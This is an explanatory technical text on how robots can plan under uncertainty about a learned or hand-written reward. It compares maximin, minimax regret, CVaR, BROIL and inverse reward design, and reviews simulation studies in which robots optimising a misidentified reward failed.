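Suppose a delivery robot can cross a patch of ground or go round it. The robot can see the patch, but nobody has told it whether the person minds wheels there. Crossing earns a reward of 10 if the person doesn't mind and −20 if they do. The detour earns 6 either way. The robot assigns a 10% probability to the person minding, so the expected reward for crossing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. This is more than 6, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses.

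Other rules look at the bad cases. Let W be the set of weights that the robot considers plausible.

Maximin picks the plan whose worst reward is highest:

maximise over ξ: min over w in W of w · φ(ξ)

Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over ξ: max over w in W of [ (best reward any plan earns under w) − w · φ(ξ) ]

Value at risk (VaR) at a share q is the largest reward that the plan meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − q. With q = 10%, the robot judges a plan by the largest reward it has at least a 90% chance of reaching.

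Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a share q is the plan's average reward over the worst share q of the posterior. If the robot stores the posterior as 1,000 equally likely samples and q is 10%, it averages the 100 lowest rewards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that also works when the cut falls in the middle of a lump of probability:

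CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − reward)] / q )

They label the worst 10% by α = 0.9, where some other authors would write 0.1. Their own rule, BROIL, mixes the mean with CVaR, using a number λ between 0 and 1 that the user sets:

score = λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

| Rule, at a 10% chance of harm | Crossing | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 7 | 6 | cross |
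| Worst reward (maximin) | −20 | 6 | detour |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 26 | 4 | detour |
| VaR, worst 10% | 10 | 6 | cross |
| VaR, worst 5% | −20 | 6 | detour |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −20 | 6 | detour |
| Half mean, half CVaR | −6.5 | 6 | detour |

Under the mix, crossing scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ), which exceeds 6 only if λ is above about 0.96. A user who wants the robot to cross therefore has to put almost all the weight on the average.

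VaR at 10% leaves out the harm altogether, because the harm falls just inside the share that it excludes. A planner using it would still cross if the loss were 2,000 instead of 20. Brown and colleagues cite this failure to account for rare catastrophes as one reason to prefer CVaR.

The rules also respond differently when the probability of harm changes.

| Chance of harm | Most probable estimate | Expected reward | CVaR, worst 10% | Maximin and minimax regret |
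|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | cross | cross | cross | detour |
| 10% | cross | cross | detour | detour |
| 20% | cross | detour | detour | detour |
| 60% | detour | detour | detour | detour |

When the probability of harm is 20%, the expected reward of crossing falls to 4. A robot that plans with the mean reward therefore goes round, having switched at 13.3%. A robot that plans with the most probable estimate still treats the ground as harmless, and it keeps crossing until harm is more likely than not. With CVaR, the robot switches at 1.3%, because averaging over only the worst tenth of the posterior gives the harm ten times as much weight.

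Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities, so a harmful candidate in W counts in full however unlikely it is. Under a noisy choice model, no answer brings a candidate's probability to zero, so the designer must decide which candidates are plausible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) draws samples from the posterior and plans for the worst one. The robot's caution therefore depends on how many samples it draws. If harmful candidates have a total probability of 1%, at least one appears in a set of 10 samples about 10% of the time, in a set of 100 about 63% of the time, and in a set of 1,000 nearly always.

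Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. Suppose the worst possible reward on the patch is 5 instead of −20. A planner using maximin still takes the detour, since 6 is more than 5. A planner using minimax regret crosses the patch, because crossing earns at most 1 less than the better plan, while the detour can earn 4 less.

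Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that minimax regret also gives a guarantee. If the chosen plan's largest regret is δ, no other plan beats it by more than δ under any reward function in W. In the original example δ is 4. If the robot instead chooses at random, crossing with probability 4/30, its expected regret is about 3.5 whichever reward is true. Manski describes the same idea for a planner who splits a population between two medical treatments to avoid relying entirely on one.

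The guarantee covers only the plans that the robot compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) instead aims for a close estimate of the weights, because that carries over to other sets of options, whereas a regret bound generally does not. How much the estimate guarantees in a new task still depends on how far apart the new plans' features are.

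### What the rules cost to compute

All these rules take little computation when the robot has a fixed list of trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories and 1,000 sampled weight vectors, the computer fills in a table of a million rewards and uses it to pick a trajectory. Planning is harder when the robot has to choose an action in every state, because even ten states with five actions each allow almost ten million deterministic policies.

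Linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, handles maximin and CVaR in such problems. VaR is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that minimax regret is NP-hard too. To find a policy's largest regret, the computer must search for a reward function and a rival policy at the same time. Oh and Kim reduce the work by considering only rivals that are optimal for some plausible reward. Each such policy has a consistent reward set, the rewards for which it is optimal, and their algorithm finds all these policies by crossing the borders from one set to the next. Regan and Boutilier instead relax the problem into one that a linear program can solve, with an average error well under 10% in their random test problems.

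Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a variant of worst-case planning in which the robot picks the worst weights separately at every step instead of once for the whole trajectory. Suppose a trajectory has features (0, 2) in its first half and (2, 0) in its second, and the candidates are the laptop reward and the person reward. Over the whole trajectory it earns 2 under either candidate. If the worst candidate is picked separately for each half, it earns 0 + 0, as if the person changed their mind midway about what matters. This variant makes planning easier because the reward is again a sum over steps, but it is too pessimistic, since it can score a trajectory lower than any reward in the posterior would.

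### What an answer is worth

The robot could also ask the person about the patch before it sets off. If the answer is always right, the robot crosses when the ground is harmless and takes the detour when it is not. At a 10% chance of harm, its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, compared with 7 without the answer. Asking is therefore better than crossing or detouring without asking if the person's time and the delay reduce the reward by less than 2.6.

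The 2.6 is also the expected regret of crossing, which has a 10% chance of losing 26. In general, if the robot would otherwise follow the plan with the highest expected reward, a perfect answer is worth that plan's expected regret.

| Chance of harm | Best expected reward without asking | Expected reward with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.96 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
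| 13.3% | 6 | 9.47 | 3.47 |
| 20% | 6 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The robot is most unsure about the reward at even odds, but the answer is worth less there than at a probability of 13.3%, where the two plans tie. So the question that reveals the most about the weights is not always the most useful one for planning.

People's answers are less reliable than this. If the chance of harm is 10% and the person is right with probability a, the answer is worth 6.2a − 3.6. That is 1.98 at 90% reliability, but only 0.93 at the 73% reliability in the earlier example. Below about 58%, where the formula turns negative, the answer is worth nothing because the robot would cross whatever the person said.

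If a robot replaces its posterior with the mean, it treats crossing as worth exactly 7 and the detour as worth exactly 6, and no answer could change those numbers. It has to keep the separate candidate objectives to work out which answers would change its plan.

The value of an answer about the objective differs sharply between the cautious rules. Under each rule, this value is the robot's score when it asks first and acts on the answer, minus the best score it could get without asking.

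| Rule, at a 10% chance of harm | Score without asking | Score with a free, perfect answer | Most the robot would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Maximin | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 4 (regret) | 0 (regret) | 4 |

A maximin robot never gives up reward to ask a question, because the detour already guarantees 6 and no answer can improve on that if the ground is harmful. A minimax-regret robot counts the missed short cut as a loss, so it will give up more reward for an answer than the mean planner will. With the weighted coin, the most it will give up falls from 4 to about 3.5. Maximin is therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants a robot that is careful and also asks for help.

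### When to hedge and when to ask

Asking is better when someone can answer in time and the answer will be useful again. Ten similar trips raise the value of a perfect answer from 2.6 to 26, while the effort of asking stays the same. The robots in this work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues only hedge, but the researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to dealing with wrong objectives.

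Hedging makes sense when nobody can answer a question in time and a mistake would be serious. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that detects an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes. The vacuum cleaner can carry on because a mistake would do much less harm.

The best choice also depends on whether the harm is reversible. Suppose the robot has to make two trips and can either cross the patch with a 20% chance of harm or take the detour, which is better for a single trip. If the person complains after a bad crossing and the harm ends there, the robot can cross once, learn whether the person minds, and then take the route the person prefers. This has an expected total reward of 13.2, compared with 12 for two detours. If the harm is instead permanent, with a reward of −20 on each trip, crossing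 has an expected total of 8, so the robot should take the detour. A planner that maximises expected reward makes both choices without any added aversion to risk, as long as its model accounts for whether the damage is permanent.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. The designers can correct the reward at once, but the equipment stays broken. He models the situation as a game in which the person reveals the objective only after the robot has begun to act, and the robot maximises expected performance over the plausible objectives. In the path example, the robot could take a route with an extra penalty of 1 to the edge of the patch, where the answer will arrive. At a 10% chance of harm, this route has an expected reward of 8.6, compared with 7 for crossing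 directly. The robot accepts the penalty to keep both plans open because it expects to learn more.

Turner also proposes a method for robots that lack a good list of plausible objectives. It penalises the robot for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. In his small test worlds, the penalty produced careful behaviour even when he picked the other tasks at random.

### Rewards have no natural zero

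The plan that a worst-case rule such as maximin chooses depends on what counts as a reward of zero. No answer to a preference query reveals this, so the weakness is hard to avoid when the reward is learned from comparisons.

In the two-reward example, the trajectories A, B and C have features (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.8, 1.8). Their worst rewards are 1, 1 and 1.8, so maximin picks C. Suppose the designer lowers the zero point of the first feature's scale by 1, which adds 1 to that feature for every trajectory. The features become (3, 1), (2, 2) and (2.8, 1.8), the worst rewards become 1, 2 and 1.8, and maximin switches to B. Nobody's preferences have changed, since both candidate rewards still rank the trajectories as before.

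Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who identified this problem, show that if the designer sets the features of one action to zero, that action has a reward of zero under every candidate. Maximin then selects it over any alternative that is worse under even one candidate. In the path example, if rewards are measured relative to the detour, crossing gets 4 or −26, and maximin selects the detour. If they are measured relative to crossing, the detour gets −4 or 26, and maximin selects crossing. CVaR has the same weakness, and so does any mix that includes it. Expected reward does not, because a new zero point changes the expected reward of every plan by the same amount.

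A designer who uses a worst-case rule therefore has to choose a reference behaviour to measure rewards against. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three:

- The initial state. The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure, which suits a robot in a warehouse better than a car on a motorway.
- The typical features of the behaviour that the robot's designer saw in training. The robot then falls back on what it used to do. This did best in their own small comparison, but they put that down to the similarity between the training and test maps and expect the right choice to vary.
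- The other trajectories the robot could take. Under each candidate, the robot subtracts a quantity that is large when many good trajectories are available.

The last of these comes close to regret. The quantity is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all trajectories, which is only slightly more than the best reward when one trajectory is much better than the rest. For the path example it is 10.02 if the ground is harmless and 6.00 if it is not, so the adjusted scores are almost exactly the negative regrets.

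Another option, from Brown and colleagues, is for a robot that has seen demonstrations to measure each plan by how much better or worse it does than the demonstrator. This is sensible if the demonstrator was good, but it makes the robot less likely to do anything the demonstrator did not do.

Minimax regret avoids the choice by comparing each plan with the best plan under the same reward, but the result then depends on which plans are available. In the earlier version where crossing earns 10 or 5 and the detour earns 6, a robot using minimax regret crosses. It would never take a third route that earns −20 if the ground is harmless and 12 if it is not, since that route's regret could reach 30. But adding the route raises the largest regret of crossing from 1 to 7 and that of the detour from 4 to 6, so the robot now prefers the detour. A planner that searches a little longer may thus reverse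 its ranking of two plans it had already found. Ranking plans by expected reward avoids this problem.

### The price of caution

Regan and Boutilier criticise maximin for producing conservative policies. To illustrate this with the path example, suppose the robot can also stay at home, and even the detour slightly bothers the person if they mind wheels on the ground.

| Plan | Reward if harmless | Reward if harmful | Expected reward at 10% | Largest regret |
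|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −20 | 7 | 20 |
| Detour | 6 | −1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A robot that plans by maximin stays at home, giving up an expected reward of 5.3 to avoid a possible loss of 1. When the posterior contains enough candidate objectives, nearly every useful action is bad under at least one of them, so the robot may do nothing. Brown and colleagues mention a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a pot of gold.

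One defence of caution is that maximin is only its most extreme form. Minimax regret takes the detour, because staying at home could mean missing a reward of 10. An equal mix of the mean and CVaR also takes it, with a score of 2.15, although CVaR alone stays at home. These rules still give up some expected reward. In the original example, the detour earns 1 less on average but avoids a 10% chance of −20.

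If −20 already expresses everything the person dislikes about the harm, then expected reward gives the harm the right weight, and giving up expected reward for extra caution counts it twice. The case for extra caution rests on doubts about the numbers. Manski recommends rules such as minimax regret to decision makers who do not find it credible to put probabilities on the possibilities. A robot with a few answers does have probabilities, but they may change easily. One more answer that is right 73% of the time would move the chance of harm from 10% to either 4% or 23%, and the mean planner would choose different plans at those two values.

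The robot also cannot count on good and bad luck to even out, because a mistake about one person's preferences repeats on every trip. If it crossed 100 patches whose chances of harm were independent, its total would fall below the 600 it would earn from detours only about 12% of the time. If it instead crosses 100 times for the same person and learns nothing, it has a 90% chance of earning 1,000 and a 10% chance of losing 2,000. The expected total is still 700, so a planner that trusts its probabilities should cross. Someone who has only one such robot may reasonably view this risk differently from a company that runs thousands for customers with different tastes.

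### Reward functions that are not on the list

All these rules use only the reward functions that the robot considers. Manski says that decision theory in general assumes a complete list of possibilities and does not deal with the ones nobody thought of. If every candidate gives crossing a reward of 10, the robot will cross under maximin, minimax regret, CVaR and expected reward, and a question about the ground will have zero value under each rule. The minimax regret guarantee fails too, since it covers only the candidates in W.

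A natural response is to consider more candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this by treating a hand-written reward as evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind. The robot stays uncertain about any reward weight that made no difference in those situations, which gives it a reason to avoid unfamiliar ones. They add that this works only if the prior gives some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue values, a reward that is linear in those values is unlikely to capture what the person cares about.

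A wider list also makes the worst cases worse, so a maximin planner is more likely to stay at home. Planners that use expected reward or the mix handle a wider list better, because they can give an unlikely candidate a small weight. But someone has to choose that weight before the robot has any relevant answers, and in the path example, whether the mean planner crosses depends on whether the weight is 10% or 14%.

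## Simulated robots that trust a wrong estimate and robots that plan cautiously

Theory does not settle how often a wrong estimate leads to bad behaviour or how much a cautious planning rule helps, but researchers can measure both in simulation. They specify the true reward, and a program uses it to answer the comparison questions. The robot sees only the answers. The researchers can then score the robot's plan with the true reward, which nobody can do exactly with a human user.

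### A spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this for three tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to produce trajectories that ranged from excellent to very poor. Every possible pair of 324 such trajectories gave 52,326 comparisons, thousands of times more than a person teaching the coffee arm would answer, and they used the true reward to label each one without error. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, then ran a reinforcement learning algorithm for a million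 steps to find behaviour that scored well under the learned reward.

The network correctly ranked 97% of pairs of unseen trajectories in Reacher, 98% in Feeding and 93% in Itch Scratching, but the robots that optimised its reward still failed.

| Task | Reward the robot optimised | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | learned | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
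| Reacher | true | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | learned | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | true | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | learned | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | true | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the failing robot scored higher under the learned reward than the competent one did. The search for high-scoring behaviour therefore worked, and the learned reward caused the failures.

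The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In a simplified version of the task, y is the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward is minus the distance to the mouth, −|y|. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where −|y| equals y, so a network that learns y as the reward ranks all pairs of these trajectories correctly. At y = 10, however, the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is 10. A robot that maximises the learned reward will therefore keep moving the spoon further past the mouth, because the learned reward keeps increasing.

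The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly mattered at the speeds in the data, but the optimiser could raise the speed so far beyond them that the speed term outweighed everything else. In terms of the regret bound, optimisation had made the feature distance very large. The problem did not show up in test accuracy because the test pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs.

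More data helped in some tasks much more than in others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, but Reacher never got above 10% and Itch Scratching never above about 1%. Tien and colleagues also tried a running task in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again scored the worse policy higher, but with 52,326 it scored the expert clearly higher. This is mildly encouraging for robots like the coffee arm, which have few features for a learner to confuse.

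### Irrelevant features, noise and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. The Reacher network received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates, none of which affects the true reward. The robot's performance fell almost linearly as they left in more of these irrelevant features. Removing irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, however, because the misleading pattern involves the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does matter. A learned reward can therefore depend on a feature in the wrong way even when the designer has chosen the right features.

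They also simulated people who make mistakes. One kind followed the choice model with β = 1, another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, a third gave less weight to the early part of each trajectory, and a fourth skipped pairs in which both options were bad. Behaviour got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The first kind mislabelled only about 3% of the pairs. One network with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than another with less training data and 98.5% accuracy.

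The reward functions themselves show the same pattern. Tien and colleagues compared them using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. The Feeding reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers over the behaviour in the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it over the behaviour that appeared during optimisation (0.164 against 0.130).

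Hiding information from the learned reward reduced success the most. In the Feeding task, when the reward network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon neatly to the mouth but spilled the contents on the way, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. When the network could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is well above the 60% in the table, probably because the reward network was larger. A robot that could not observe the food but optimised the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could do the task without seeing the food as long as the reward took the food into account.

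In Itch Scratching, the network failed even though its inputs contained all the necessary information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, moves far enough from its last point of contact and does not press too hard. The network did not learn this combination from the raw measurements, even with more data or capacity. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred. Linear rewards with hand-picked features already include this kind of information, provided that the designer thinks of the right features.

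One possible remedy is to keep the robot close to the behaviour in the training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training behaviour from optimised behaviour and used it to estimate the difference between them. In Feeding, hiding the food raised this estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. But when they subtracted the estimate from the learned reward as a penalty, at four strengths, the robot did even worse. The classifier was fixed before the robot's training began, and the robot apparently found behaviour that exploited the classifier's errors as well as those in the learned reward. A classifier that keeps learning might do better, and Tien and colleagues expect that some penalty of this kind can work. The estimate was also an imperfect sign of trouble, since in Feeding it rose from 4.7 to 7.0 when they removed the irrelevant features.

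Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons of the robot's own behaviour during training. Over 50 rounds, the program took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and retrained the reward and the policy. The learned reward's test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed poorly. Tien and colleagues call this a preliminary test. The program compared every available pair instead of searching for pairs that would expose the reward's error.

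### Choosing comparisons that separate cause from coincidence

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds around such misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so an agent that confuses still water with success may stop anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training but not during testing. They limited low-reward runs to at most 10% of the recorded runs, since real systems rarely collect many failures.

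The remedy, IMPEC, keeps a distribution over the network's weights. It picks the recorded run whose place in a ranking would give the most information about those weights, and asks the person to compare that run with others until the run's place is clear. If the new run beats the fifth in the ranking, it also beats everything below the fifth, so a few answers yield many comparisons. Each method was allowed 300 questions on four of the tasks and 600 on the other two.

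| Task | Mean return, random pairs | Mean return, pairs chosen by information gain | Mean return, IMPEC | p-value, IMPEC better than random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves in testing | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

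Each average covers only five runs, and results varied widely because a run usually either found the real goal or settled on the false one. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and random pairs failed six times (p = 0.08). The difference is in the same direction across the tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as not particularly strong.

More surprisingly, the third column shows that choosing individual pairs by how much the answer should reveal, the usual form of active querying, had no statistically reliable advantage over choosing them at random. IMPEC reduces to this method without the ranking, and it then failed in six of 25 runs, as often as random pairs did, so a robot may ask informative questions and still learn the wrong reward.

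IMPEC's ability to learn from few questions also depends on accurate answers. Placing a new run among 30 ranked runs takes about five comparisons, and a person who is right 73% of the time gets all five right only about a fifth of the time. One error would put the run in the wrong place and produce several false comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low in their tests and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

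### Treating a written reward as evidence

The methods so far produce a single reward that the robot trusts. Suppose the feeding robot instead kept both y and −|y| as candidates, with equal probability. Stopping at the mouth scores 0 under both. Going on to y = 10 scores 10 under y and −10 under −|y|. Both options average 0, but going on risks the −10, so a robot with any aversion to bad cases would stop at the mouth.

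Hadfield-Menell and colleagues created this kind of uncertainty about rewards that people write by hand. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment. The probability that the designer would write w̃ if the true weights were w is proportional to exp(β w · φ̃), where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives

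P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ stands for the feature totals each reward would produce.

Suppose the features count steps on dirt, grass and lava, and the training map has no lava. With φ̃ = (10, 1, 0), the product w · φ̃ is the grass weight plus ten times the dirt weight. The lava weight is multiplied by zero here and in every term of Z(w). The designer's choice is therefore equally likely whether the true reward punishes lava severely or ignores it, so the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior.

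Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling a limited number of rewards or by replacing the sum with one over trajectories. The second method is equivalent to assuming that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and then running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

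They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. There were four versions:

- The robot has a feature for lava, but the designer never thought about it.
- Two sensors agree about the terrain in training. In testing, lava looks like the target to one of them and like grass to the other.
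- The robot has no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values depend on the terrain. The designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The designer trains a classifier to recognise those three terrains and writes a reward on its output, so the robot has to label lava as one of them.

In each version the researchers counted how many runs touched lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. The cautious robot planned for the worst of a set of rewards sampled from the posterior, and it touched lava less often in all four versions. It did about as well with raw measurements as with a ready-made lava feature. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because one lava cell misclassified as the target is enough to attract the robot.

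An earlier trial run compared ways of planning for the worst case. Picking the worst weights separately at every step worked substantially better than picking them once for the whole trajectory, although it is more pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the small number of samples. A planner that picks once per trajectory needs the same sampled reward to be low for every risky terrain, whereas a step-by-step planner can use a different sample for each terrain.

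The experiment has two gaps. It counted contact with lava but not the reward lost by avoiding it, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The only baseline was the literal robot, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the inference and how much from the worst-case planning. A robot that planned with the posterior mean might have gained little, because with a prior for lava centred on zero, it would have treated lava as neutral.

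### Trading average reward against the worst cases

BROIL, the rule from Brown and colleagues that mixes expected reward with CVaR, allows a finer comparison because a single number, λ, shifts the planner from pure caution at 0 to pure expected reward at 1. In their first test, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, and more so as the machine ages. The planner had no demonstrations, only 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior, and CVaR averaged over the worst 1% of them.

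At λ = 1 the planner never replaced anything, since doing nothing was cheaper on average at every age. At λ = 0 it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and replaced those of some middle-aged ones at random, with fixed probabilities. Values in between gave intermediate policies. Brown and colleagues found that giving up a little expected reward greatly improved CVaR.

The second test started from one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The demonstrator walked to the exit on white cells only, which suggests that red is worse but doesn't show by how much. The demonstrator also never visited some cells on the far side of the red area. From those cells, the robot could cut through red or take a longer white route.

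Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and with LPAL, which plans for the worst case. These two baselines try to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, and both produced erratic policies. The maximum-entropy robot sometimes walked away from the exit, and the LPAL robot avoided red cells but did not always leave promptly. BROIL had a higher expected reward and a higher CVaR than either baseline.

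That advantage was partly built in, because the researchers scored each policy over the posterior with the same two measures that BROIL maximises, while the other methods optimised something else. Comparing BROIL's own settings is more informative. The planner with λ = 1 took the short cut through red. The behaviour of the fully cautious planners depended on the zero point used for reward. The one that measured reward relative to the demonstrator avoided red altogether. The one that used absolute reward took a short cut through a single red cell, because white cells might also carry large penalties and the long route crosses many of them.

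BROIL's linear program needs a list of states and actions and a known model of how actions change the state. It handled thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, but it can't be used for a robot arm with continuous motion. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore adapted the rule to policy gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small adjustments. Their version, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward function, and gives extra influence on the next adjustment to the share of reward functions under which the policy scores worst.

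Suppose there are ten equally likely reward functions, λ is 0.5 and CVaR covers the worst 20%. The two rewards under which the policy scores worst then have an influence of 0.30 each, and the other eight have 0.05 each. The next adjustment therefore mostly improves the policy under those two. After that, other rewards may become the worst and receive the extra influence. Scoring the policy under ten rewards takes more computation but no more runs of the robot, which usually use the most resources.

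Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL with reward distributions they specified in advance and with posteriors learned from preferences over demonstrated trajectories. They report that it produced behaviour ranging from risk-neutral to risk-averse. When the demonstrations were ambiguous, it outperformed leading imitation-learning methods, which tended to overfit to a single reward function.

### An unknown tile and a hundred random grids

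*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A robot stands in the corner of a grid and knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the short route to the goal. Its prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which would make sense whether or not the tile is worth crossing.

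| Reward assumed for planning | Value of crossing | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 8.0 | across the tile |
| Posterior mean minus two standard deviations | 2.7 | round the tile |

Going round is worth 5.2. A penalty of two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing by 5.3, so the robot would switch routes at a penalty of about one standard deviation. Someone has to choose the number of standard deviations, which plays the same role as λ in BROIL.

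The example shows that the two plans differ, but not which is better. To compare them, Bajgar and colleagues used 100 random grids of 64 tiles, each with a randomly drawn reward and none arranged to favour caution. The robot saw five demonstrations of five steps each, which covered at most 25 tiles, and planned either for the mean reward or for CVaR over the worst 10% of the posterior.

They did this with three ways of computing the posterior. ValueWalk is a slow sampling method, and they treat its posterior as correct. QVIRL is their own faster approximation, and AVRIL is an earlier one. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. The last two columns use the ValueWalk posterior for every method. Their values can exceed 100 because a plan may score higher under the rewards the robot considers likely than the best plan scores under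 the true reward.

| Posterior used for planning | Planning rule | Return under the true reward | Mean return over the posterior | CVaR of the return, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

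With the accurate posterior, caution made no measurable difference to the true return, since each average has a standard error of between 1 and 2. It lowered the mean return over the posterior by 4.4 points and raised CVaR by 2.2. The trade-off was worse with QVIRL, where the mean fell by 16.8 points and CVaR rose by 0.7. Caution helped a great deal only with AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues write that it lowered the mean return for all the methods, but with AVRIL the mean rose from 5.4 to 27.1.

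AVRIL's posterior was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for a tile's reward contained the true value only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. Planning cautiously seems to have partly compensated for this, but the cautious AVRIL robot still earned about half as much reward as a robot that planned for the mean of an accurate posterior. In these grids, accurate uncertainty estimates mattered far more than the planning rule.

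These are averages over 100 grids, so a few disasters that the cautious robot avoided could go unnoticed. The rewards also came from a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare. Caution should matter more where a small share of tiles is catastrophic.

### What a simulated test assumes

The cautious planners did best in tasks that contained a trap. In Lavaland the only unfamiliar terrain was lava. In the machine problem, the researchers gave inaction a low average cost with a long tail, which makes a mean planner and a CVaR planner choose differently. Such tasks can show that a planner detects its own uncertainty and acts on it, but not how often a real robot should do so, because that depends on how often unfamiliar things turn out to be harmful. For the delivery robot in the earlier example, going round an unfamiliar patch is better on average only if more than 13.3% of such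 patches are harmful. In Lavaland 100% were, and a test in which 5% were would have favoured the literal robot if the stakes were similar.

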